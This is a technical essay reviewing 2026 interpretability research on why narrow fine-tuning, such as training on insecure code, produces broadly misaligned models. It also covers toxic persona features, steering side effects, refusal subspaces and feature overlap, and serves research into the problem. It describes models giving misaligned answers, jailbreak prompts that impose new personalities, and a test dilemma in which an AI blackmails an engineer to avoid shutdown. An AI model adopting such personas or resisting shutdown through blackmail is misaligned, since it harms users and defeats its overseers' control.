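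Fine-tuning changes weights, and a weight change affects some inputs more than others. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a step of gradient descent on one input x shifts the output for another input x′ in proportion to x · x′, much as editing one fact also changes others with overlapping keys. A coding example can therefore affect the reply to "hey I feel bored" only if the two prompts' activations overlap. Suppose the activations have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.3, and the insecure-code and toxic features have a cosine of 0.2. The toxic readout on the second prompt then rises by only 6% as much as the insecure-code readout rose on the first.

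Much of the change from fine-tuning seems to reach other prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. But the shifts can overlap because the prompts share a format or call for similar processing, so this isn't evidence that unrelated features are packed together.

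### Are insecure code and toxicity neighbours?

Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on secure and insecure code. One secure program makes a file readable only by its owner, while an insecure one gives every user full access. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the 100 features most correlated with each kind of code and with toxic text, then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the lists. They also counted the models' misaligned answers to eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

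| Model | Overlap, insecure code and toxicity | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Overlap, secure code and toxicity | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 0.047 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 0.044 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 0.045 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 0.076 | 11 |

None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. In all five, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic ones, and insecure code caused more misalignment. Bad advice on health, careers and law followed the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B, with overlaps of 0.25 to 0.28, compared with about 0.05 for good advice. As Gemma-2 2B trained on insecure code, its activations on the eight questions moved towards the insecure-code and toxic features together, and it gave more misaligned answers.

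In Gemma-2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 100 random directions to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.05 with it on average. The secure-code features are therefore about as close to toxicity as chance would put them, while the insecure-code features are four times closer, a gap that arbitrary crowding would not produce.

Some features may be on both lists. A feature has a cosine of 1 with itself, so 17 shared features out of 100 would be enough to raise the average from 0.05 to 0.209. Minegishi and colleagues found the insecure-code features by asking the model to classify each sample as secure or insecure and recording its activations at the end of the prompt. A feature that meant roughly "something is wrong here" could respond to insecure code, bad medical advice and abuse. If fine-tuning on one of these strengthened that feature, any effect on the others would come from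 their shared use of it.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest instead that the features are close because they occur together in text. For example, people discussing careless file permissions on informal forums often use angry or unsafe language. In the researchers' toy network, which had to store six features in two dimensions, features that occurred together ended up side by side. Elhage and colleagues found that such features were nearly perpendicular when the network had enough dimensions.

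If this is right, the neighbouring features are related through the training text, much like "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. The leak would still count as interference, because the two features are distinct. But the overlap would reflect something the model had learned about the world, and it would give no reason to expect fine-tuning on insecure code to damage the model's knowledge of unrelated subjects, such as tide tables.

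### Where the measurements fit badly

The theory is worse at predicting which models become misaligned. Llama has the highest overlap but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has 81 with about half the overlap. Overlap and misalignment fall together across the three Gemma models, but across all five models the correlation is about 0.03. The comparison is rough, because the SAEs differ and the same training may change some models more than others.

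The results for secure code are harder to explain by closeness to toxic features. Secure code produced 56 misaligned answers in Gemma-2 2B, even though its overlap with toxic features was at chance level. Insecure code produced fewer in Llama, with an overlap of 0.303. Something else must be involved, perhaps a general weakening of the model's earlier safety training. Minegishi and colleagues describe the secure-code result as consistent with the original study by Betley and colleagues, but according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that study found no such effect from secure code.

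The effect of width is also mixed. The largest Gemma model has twice as many dimensions as the smallest, and its overlap between insecure code and toxicity is 33% lower, close to the 29% that random crowding predicts. But the secure-code overlap, the one that looks random, does not fall. After fine-tuning on incorrect health advice, the smallest model gave 297 misaligned answers, the middle model 546, and the largest 22.

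Minegishi and colleagues also used overlap to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure samples, then removed the half whose activations were closest to the toxic features. In Gemma-2 2B, this reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, while removing a random half reduced them only to 84. In the 9B model, filtering reduced them from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them to 53. But in the 2B model, asking a language model to pick out the dangerous code to remove worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 59.

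The filter may simply have been good at finding insecure samples, since training on secure code alone had produced 56 misaligned answers in the same model. But the filtered model predicted insecure code slightly better than the model trained on a random half, which would be surprising if the filter had removed most of the insecure samples.

Even a more selective filter would not establish that the effect of training had leaked from one feature to another. A sample's activations can be close to a toxic direction because the sample activates the toxic feature, in which case training on it could strengthen that feature directly. Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis primarily correlational, and they have not yet tested whether moving features closer together or further apart changes misalignment.

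### Learning a character

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. They could use the most influential one, which they call the toxic persona, to control misalignment and to predict which models would show it. In the pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a new personality.

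Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning may therefore have activated a character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

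If this explanation is right, insecure code and bad medical advice should strengthen the same features, a wider network should offer no protection, and the apparent motive behind the examples should matter. The security-course experiment fits the last prediction, because a teacher who supplies flawed code on request is not being malicious. Superposition could also explain that result, because a request for insecure code may already activate the insecure-code feature, so training would strengthen it less.

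Minegishi and colleagues accept that persona features become stronger and propose overlap as the reason. The disagreement is over whether the persona feature helps the model predict the training examples. If it does, training would strengthen it even if it were at right angles to every other feature. If it doesn't, it should strengthen only because it overlaps with a feature that does help. Steering experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because strengthening a toxic persona should cause toxicity regardless of why fine-tuning strengthened it.

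Wang and colleagues restored alignment by fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. This is easier to explain if the model still has its old character and needs only a little training to return to it than if training has permanently damaged many separate behaviours.

### Common directions, separate mechanisms and training data

If different narrow tasks teach the same bad character, they should change a model in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosine similarities between the weight changes from different harmful tasks. Blending the weights of two misaligned models also produced consistently harmful models.

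If leakage were the only cause, the changes would be much less alike than they are. Suppose one task strengthens a code feature and another strengthens a medical feature. Each feature has a cosine of 0.25 with the same toxic direction, and the two have nothing else in common. The cosine between the two features would then be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. A much higher similarity implies that both tasks directly strengthen something in common.

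A broad change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes this argument to the group that identified a common direction for emergent misalignment. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model needs both the tendency to give bad advice and a way to restrict it to medical questions. If the examples are all medical, training doesn't reward the restriction.

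Fine-tuning may also change a model's values through several mechanisms. Vetter and colleagues found that it strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation as well as jailbreak personas. If these features work separately, removing one would leave the others, and ablating a direction taken from one misaligned model might not reduce misalignment in another. Ablating the medical model's direction did reduce misalignment in the model trained on dangerous sports. But both models had learned to give reckless advice, so the result may not extend to one trained on insecure code or insults.

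Other researchers put more emphasis on the data. According to *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, misalignment spreads more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying function, when a prompt allows a coherent harmful answer, and when the model has learned the behaviour reliably. The mix of pretraining data also affects the outcome.

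A related experiment makes simple superposition look less likely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used a synthetic dataset with five domains and retrained an aligned model to misbehave in one of them. Misbehaviour spread further to the other domains on tasks the aligned model had performed more accurately. The paper suggests that well-learned tasks use computations the domains share, which would be shared use. Superposition would more naturally predict less spread on well-learned tasks, because models usually learn frequent tasks best, and frequent features tend to overlap less with others.

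### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf tested the persona explanation by trying to prevent a model from using the persona. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description.

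Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from these differences for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. Adding the part they shared to the untouched model's activations caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

Removing that part from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its score for following that data fell from 0.902 to zero, though Nadaf notes that this score is not independent evidence because it comes from the same alignment ratings. Giving reckless advice on one subject may require the reckless character, and if so, engineers could not block the broad change without blocking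 the narrow one.

Constraining the weights caused similar damage. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a set of weight directions that several misaligned models shared. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than a random constraint did, but it also made the model worse at portraying a bad character on request. It scored 3.50 on that ability, compared with 9.56 under the random constraint. A clean edit would remove villainy from the assistant's values but still let it write a convincing villain.

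Other results are harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code increased this preference more than educational code did on 69% of groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. Ordinary, harmless chat increased it even more. Much of the early increase therefore has little to do with malice, and the same may be true of what secure code did to Gemma-2 2B. By the end of training, the educational versions gave slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure ones (4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

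The persona explanation also predicts that bad examples from several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same number from one. Nadaf found some support for this. Training on four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, compared with 116 after merging four separately trained models. But the comparison reversed when Nadaf also accounted for changes in the probability of aligned answers, and using more subjects did not reliably make the judged answers more misaligned.

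Nadaf's attempts to edit the persona out of the weights after training all failed. In one case, adding the persona direction to the edited model's activations brought the misalignment back at the same low dose as before the edit. Nadaf suspects that the edits changed the wrong weights, because the weight directions used in the edits overlapped with the misalignment direction only at chance level. An engineer who has found a goal in the activations may still not know which weights to change.

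The direction of an edit during training can also matter. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating for the push. This fits the success of Chen and colleagues' preventive method, which pushes the model the other way.

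### When developers want a value to spread

Alignment training depends on the same kind of generalisation, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

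Training worked better on a dataset in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave thoughtful advice. This dataset reduced misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero with only 3 million word fragments, compared with about 85 million in the set of near-copies. It also produced the best overall result on the separate audits. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential, since misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act.

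The result fits better with the model learning a set of reasons or a character that it can apply in both settings than with values spreading according to how closely the training situation resembles the test. If resemblance alone determined the spread, the near-copies should have done best. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. The comparison doesn't rule out superposition, because situations that look different can still activate overlapping features. Kutasov and colleagues do not have a full explanation of the mechanism.

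Such broad improvement is unusual. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Leakage does not easily explain why good training spreads less than bad, because the formula is the same for good and bad features. But a model that already behaves well in most situations has less room to improve than to get worse, so the comparison is uneven.

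How a value spreads can also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications for their behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models could end up with different values. The documents may have changed which features overlap, or they may have led each model to learn a different explanation of why the examples were good. In either case, an engineer could not use the fine-tuning examples alone to predict how a value edit would spread.

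## Does overlap between features predict where the damage falls?

If interference causes collateral damage, engineers could use the angles between a model's directions to predict which behaviours an edit would disturb. Some practitioners already rely on this idea. Before using a steering vector, they check that it is nearly at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Three studies from 2026 compared overlap with side effects, and a fourth changed the overlap to see whether edits then caused fewer side effects.

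### Steering about 50 behaviours and scoring 67

The largest comparison is *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which covered 67 behaviours, from showing empathy to making the smallest possible change to a program. It built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at a layer near the middle. It kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 for the three models respectively. Each model answered each of 96 prompts four times at each of five steering strengths, and another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

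A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 of the other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest change in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies clearly also made it offer more unrequested suggestions.

The larger Gemma model had side effects in 49% of pairs, compared with 33% in the smaller one. If interference caused the side effects, the larger model should have had fewer, because it is also wider. But it generally received stronger edits, so the comparison is rough.

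In a small control test, a push along a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant side effect. This is evidence against the simplest version of interference, in which side effects come from thousands of small, accidental overlaps between features. In the idealised network described earlier, a push along a random direction shifts other features' readouts about as much as a push along a real feature does, so if this version were right, random vectors should cause about as many side effects as real ones.

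Later layers may filter out such small shifts, in which case the damage must come from larger, more specific overlaps or from shared use. Or the features may be crowded into a small part of the space that a random direction mostly misses, and crowding there could still do harm.

### What the cosine missed

The researchers fitted a straight line to predict each side effect from the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors. On behaviours left out of the fit, the cosine explained 6% of the variation in side effects in the smaller Gemma model, 1% in the larger one and 19% in Qwen. Rescaling the space so that heavily used directions counted for less, much as ROME does with keys, raised the Gemma figures to 22% and 23% but lowered Qwen's. An engineer could not have known which version to use without measuring the side effects. Side effects measured on two separate halves of the prompts had rank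 correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so noise doesn't explain the poor fit.

The check against the refusal direction failed too. Across about 50 vectors in each model, the correlations between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. None differs reliably from zero, but the margins of error around them rule out the moderate positive correlation that the check depends on.

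Which behaviour was affected explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the choice of vector explained 5% to 15%. A behaviour near a threshold, like answering the prop knife request, may change after a tiny shift, while another may stay the same after a much larger one. The cosine doesn't measure these differences, so it could rank side effects badly even if interference caused all of them.

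The signs of the effects are harder to explain by overlap alone. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and nearly all of these pairs showed opposite signs again when the researchers retested them. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric similarity measure gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

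A network can produce opposite effects if it reads a behaviour along a different direction from the one that steers it. Suppose two steering directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0, and the network reads the first behaviour along (1, −0.3) and the second along (0.3, 1). A push of 10 along the first steering direction raises the second behaviour's readout by 3, while the same push along the second lowers the first behaviour's readout by 3. The results therefore rule out interference as a complete explanation only if the network reads and writes each behaviour along the same direction.

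The same asymmetry can arise without any special geometry if pursuing one goal usually involves the other, but not the reverse. For example, a thorough answer normally includes caveats, but a model that stops to admit what it doesn't know may leave the rest of the question unanswered.

### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects in all three models. It ranged from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching to punchy writing and minimal answers. Steering towards almost any behaviour also made the model's answers more elaborate or more terse. By one measure, the side effects had only about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled data.

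If training packed unrelated behaviours together arbitrarily, the side effects should be less orderly and look more like the shuffled data. Shared use is a better explanation, because many of the behaviours depend on how much the model says. The judge's definitions do not seem to be responsible for the order, since pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers did not have a disproportionate share of the side effects. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the variation.

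If the behaviours always relied on one elaboration feature, they should also rise and fall together in ordinary answers, but in unsteered text the leading pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation in scores. A plausible alternative is that elaboration contaminated the vectors. Prompts for examples and prompts for initiative may both require the model to do more than the opposite prompts do, which would add some elaboration to both vectors. The strength of the pattern in each vector closely followed how much that vector lengthened or shortened the answers.

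The pattern also leaves out much of the damage that matters most for safety. In the two Gemma models, it accounted for only 41% and 43% of the squared side effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with 60% in Qwen.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, give another reason to examine the quality of the vectors. They compared the distance between a trait's positive and negative examples with the spread within each group, and this ratio predicted how well steering worked in six models (a correlation of 0.76). In artificial data with known feature directions, the ratio closely tracked how well the estimated vector matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.91), but was unrelated to the greatest overlap between features (−0.01). They did not measure side effects, and because the ratio is insensitive to overlap, it cannot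 show that overlap is harmless. Engineers can still use it to identify poor vectors with little effort before steering with them.

### Following an edit through later layers

The cosine measures overlap only in the layer where the edit happens, but interference can arise in later layers. Suppose the flattery and tide directions are at right angles in the edited layer. A later layer responds to 10 units of flattery by writing 10 units of a "praise the user" feature, whose direction there has a cosine of 0.3 with the tide direction. This shifts the tide readout by 3. Similarly, the two misalignment directions described earlier were almost at right angles but had overlapping effects in later layers.

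*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* allows for this with a forecast learned entirely from about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model. It uses a matrix W that predicts activations four or five layers later from those at the steered layer, and a probe r_j that predicts behaviour j's score from the later activations. The predicted effect of vector v_i on behaviour j is

(W v_i) · r_j.

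Using the cosine between v_i and v_j assumes that the direction that produces a behaviour is also the one that reveals it. The forecast does not require this assumption and can predict opposite effects for the two members of a pair. It also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

The researchers tested the forecast on vectors whose side effects they had not used to develop it. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for behaviours that a probe could reliably detect.

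| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Rescaled cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe only, without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the real change in activations | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

In the Gemma models, most of the improvement over the cosine came from using the probe instead of the second steering vector. In Qwen, all of it came from following the push forward. Across all 67 behaviours, following the push helped less consistently, and in Gemma-3-12B the probe alone did slightly better.

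For the tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine was right about 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods could have been chance. The forecast ranks side effects better than the cosine does, but may not be much better at predicting their direction.

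Replacing W's prediction with the real change in activations barely helped, so most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers used the real change and fitted the reading directions to the measured side effects of other vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Much of the damage therefore follows the overlap between the edit as it appears several layers later and the directions that affect behaviour there. That overlap could come from interference between crowded features, or from shared use, where a circuit uses the edited behaviour to produce the damaged one.

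An engineer with time for only a few checks might do better to check fragile behaviours, meaning those that other vectors have disturbed most, than those the forecast ranks highest. Of the five behaviours that the forecast ranked as most affected by a vector, 25% to 34% were among the largest tenth of side effects. For the five most fragile behaviours, the figure was 42% to 54%. Identifying them requires some trial edits first, but these would probably be worthwhile for a goal edit that must apply everywhere.

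### When behaviours share a final decision

Some behaviours clearly share at least one part because they end in the same choice. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on five kinds of request that models might refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive and against a platform's policy. For each kind, they compared the activations when the models were told to comply with the activations when they were told to follow safety policy strictly. They then took the two directions along which the differences between these activations varied most, which together define a plane.

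The researchers measured the overlap between two planes as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. They first removed the two components that best tracked the decision to refuse or comply, so that the overlap would not simply reflect that decision. The overlap averaged 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with less than 0.001 for random planes. Accidental crowding would not produce overlaps this large.

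Ablating the plane for one kind of request changed refusals of the other four kinds almost as much as refusals of the target kind. In the three smaller models, the average effect on the others was 91% to 96% of the effect on the target, measured as a change in the log-odds of refusing. Ablating the target's own plane had 147 to 319 times the effect of ablating random planes.

Overlap gave some indication of which pairs of features could affect each other, but it was a poor guide to the strength of the effect. Its rank correlation with effect size was 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was also positive in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, but Mistral-Small-24B did not follow this pattern. Strong effects occurred mainly when two planes overlapped and the ablated one was also close to the directions that tracked the final decision. In Gemma-2-9B, for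 example, ablating the plane for deceptive requests greatly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, while the reverse edits had much smaller effects.

The role of the final decision favours the shared-use explanation, but the design makes some of this result almost inevitable. Sharma and colleagues removed the decision components before measuring overlap, but the planes they ablated still included them. An edit that deletes part of the decision to refuse will affect every kind of request. Removing four decision components instead of two also lowered the ordinary correlation between overlap and damage from 0.43 to 0.02 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.21 to −0.04 in Mistral-7B. In those models, the overlap that predicted damage may have been mostly what remained of the decision. The evidence on closeness to the decision is also mixed, since one analysis of the larger models found bigger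 effects from planes further from it.

They also tried to separate shared parts from accidental overlap. For two pairs of request types, tested in two models, they split each pair of planes into directions that lay within 60 degrees of each other and a remainder private to each type. Removing the shared directions affected refusals of both types. They take this as evidence that the damage comes from dimensions the behaviours really share, but their rule would also count two distinct features 50 degrees apart as shared. In one Llama pair, removing the private part of the plane for sexual requests changed the log-odds of refusing by about 2.7, three times as much as removing the shared part.

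### Crowded features

Scores for whole behaviours measure interference between features only indirectly. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) looked for the disturbance inside the network. The study took 300 SAE features from each of four models, added each feature's direction to the activations at the end of a passage, and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a small threshold. It also measured stability, meaning how consistently adding the same direction changed the next-word predictions in different passages.

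Duan then looked for properties of each feature that could predict these effects before any steering. One was crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours. Interference predicts that steering a feature with close neighbours should disturb more of the others. In GPT-2-small, steering more crowded features did tend to change more later features. The rank correlation was 0.466, the strongest for any single predictor in that model.

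In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, how strongly the feature's direction directly pushes the model's next-word predictions was a better predictor of this damage than crowding, with correlations of 0.391 and 0.464. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest relationship was between stability and the length of the vector that the SAE uses to detect the feature. A combination of geometric measures, including crowding and vector lengths, predicted the number of changed features fairly well in Llama (0.540) but hardly at all in Pythia (0.087).

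These measures do not isolate interference. If an SAE has split one of the network's features into several, the pieces will look crowded, and steering one will seem to disturb the others. The study also added each direction at its original length, so longer directions steered the model more strongly. In Llama, length was closely related to the overall size of the effect, and stronger steering would change more features whatever the angles between them.

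To test whether the predictions were useful in practice, Duan used them to choose features that should steer cleanly and others that should not, then tested both groups on new passages. In GPT-2, where Duan chose features by geometry alone, the features expected to be clean caused 13% fewer changes for the same size of effect on the model's output, and their effects were more consistent. In Llama, choosing features with a broader set of predictors reduced the changes by 26% but did not significantly improve consistency. The reduction in Gemma was only 4%, and in Pythia only consistency improved.

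The benefits of selection also depended on the SAE. With an SAE four times as wide, the properties of Llama's features still predicted side effects, but choosing features by those properties helped less reliably. An engineer would need to calibrate the selection method for each model and SAE. For a goal edit, the method could help the engineer choose between several directions that affect the goal, but it would not help if the only effective direction were likely to cause side effects.

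### Changing the overlap itself

Behaviours that share parts also tend to have overlapping directions, so even a strong correlation between overlap and damage would not show that overlap causes the damage. A better test is to move the directions apart while keeping the same concepts. Edits should then cause less collateral damage if overlap is responsible. If the damage occurs because the behaviours depend on the same feature, moving that feature away from others should make no difference.

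Miller and colleagues attempted this, starting from the theorem behind the upper limit on distortion mentioned earlier. Let z be the list of feature strengths, and let G be the table of cosines between every pair of directions, with 1s on the diagonal. A readout gives Gz instead of z, so the existing interference is (G − I)z, where I is the table for directions that are all at right angles. Suppose an engineer adds s to feature j. The average squared difference between the model's output probabilities and those of a perfectly isolated edit is at most

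½ A² × [the average squared length of (G − I)z + s² × (the sum of c_jk² over every other feature k)].

Here A is the largest factor by which the output step can stretch a change in feature strengths. The first term in the brackets is the interference that exists before the edit, and the second is the interference the edit adds. In the proof, turning scores into probabilities at least halves any difference, which gives a factor of ¼ after squaring. Separating the two sources of interference can at most double the total, which raises the ¼ to ½.

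If K features are active at random, with independent strengths that average zero and have a variance of σ², the limit averaged over all features becomes

½ A² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + s²),

where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared cosine between different ones. Halving μ halves the limit. But a lower limit doesn't guarantee less damage, and in a small simulation the actual mismatch was well below it. The mismatch did fall as overlap fell.

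To reduce overlap in a real model, the researchers added a penalty to the training of an SAE with 65,536 features:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (the sum of squared dot products between pairs of directions).

A larger penalty, λ, pushes the SAE's output directions closer to right angles. The researchers inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma-2-2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and held its output directions fixed. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems so that it could adapt. They did this with no penalty and with three different penalties, producing four versions of the model. Overlap fell with each increase in the penalty, while accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly.

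The Welch bound prevents even the strictest penalty from reducing overlap much below that of random directions if all the features remain in use. So the penalty can help mainly by separating SAE directions that are unusually close together.

The main test swapped names in 30 mathematics problems. The researchers found features for 12 male first names. Wherever the feature for the name in a problem was active, they switched it off and turned on the feature for another name, so that a problem about Mike became one about David, for example. They tested 3,960 combinations. The old name almost always disappeared. The right new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty, and this share rose at each stricter setting, to 74.9% at the strictest.

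The penalty improved the edit's intended effect but did not significantly change the main measure of collateral damage, which was whether the model still solved the problem. So the experiment is better evidence that overlap makes it harder to insert a concept than it is that overlap damages unrelated skills.

Other measures of side effects gave mixed results. One scored how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap, with 1 meaning all of it. The score was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strictest penalty, but 0.746 and 0.730 with the two intermediate ones. If less overlap steadily reduced side effects, the intermediate penalties should have helped somewhat too. Comparing which features were active before and after the swap gave similarly uneven results. The wording score rose steadily from 0.761 to 0.819 in problems about animals but did not improve in problems about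 places.

This is still the closest of the four studies to a causal test, because the researchers changed the overlap deliberately and kept the original model and training data the same. The features they examined kept their meanings. But the strictest penalty left only about two thirds as many features in use, so the cleaner swaps may partly reflect a smaller set of concepts. The margins of error account for variation between examples but not between training runs, and other differences between the four versions could have contributed. A similar experiment in Llama 3.2 1B also made the right name appear more often, without a significant loss of accuracy, so the original result is less likely to be due to a lucky training run.

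The targets were also unusually easy to isolate. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name in a school mathematics problem has no bearing on the answer, so a successful swap should not affect the arithmetic. Changing a goal, by contrast, is supposed to change many of the model's answers and actions. A closer test would use the same penalty in a general-purpose model, steer it against sycophancy, and measure the effects on other behaviours. If the damage to apparently unrelated behaviours fell but the model still wrote worse sympathetic letters, that would suggest that the unrelated damage came from interference and the damage to the letters came from features that sycophancy and sympathy both use.

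## Are unrelated concepts really packed together inside these models?

The cosine between two directions is a poor guide to which behaviours an edit will disturb. This may be because large models contain plenty of harmful overlap that the cosine measures badly, or because they don't pack unrelated concepts together. Much of the evidence that they do came from studies of single neurons, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had misread that evidence.

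### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron here is one of the units in the middle of an MLP. It reads from the residual stream, calculates a single number called its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list a model's concepts by checking its neurons, but when they tried, they could not make sense of many of them. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows a neuron in a language model that responds to six unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

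Superposition offered an explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts. If a layer has to represent more features than it has neurons, each neuron must help represent several. Almost any features could share a neuron, provided they seldom occur together. This is largely why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles. Ablating one direction leaves the other feature intact, whereas ablating one neuron damages both features.

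### The case for clean neurons

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a more radical objection in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the best-known examples of arbitrary packing were mistakes. Cammarata helped find one of them with Chris Olah in 2019, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require.

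Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense either. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than one that combined cars with dogs, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

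Something similar could happen to a goal. A small model might have one neuron for pleasing people, while a larger one has separate neurons for flattery and consolation. Removing flattery from the small model would then also spoil its letters of condolence, because both use the same neuron. The larger model would avoid this damage. Damage from interference should also decrease as models get wider, so an improvement with width would not show whether shared use or interference was responsible.

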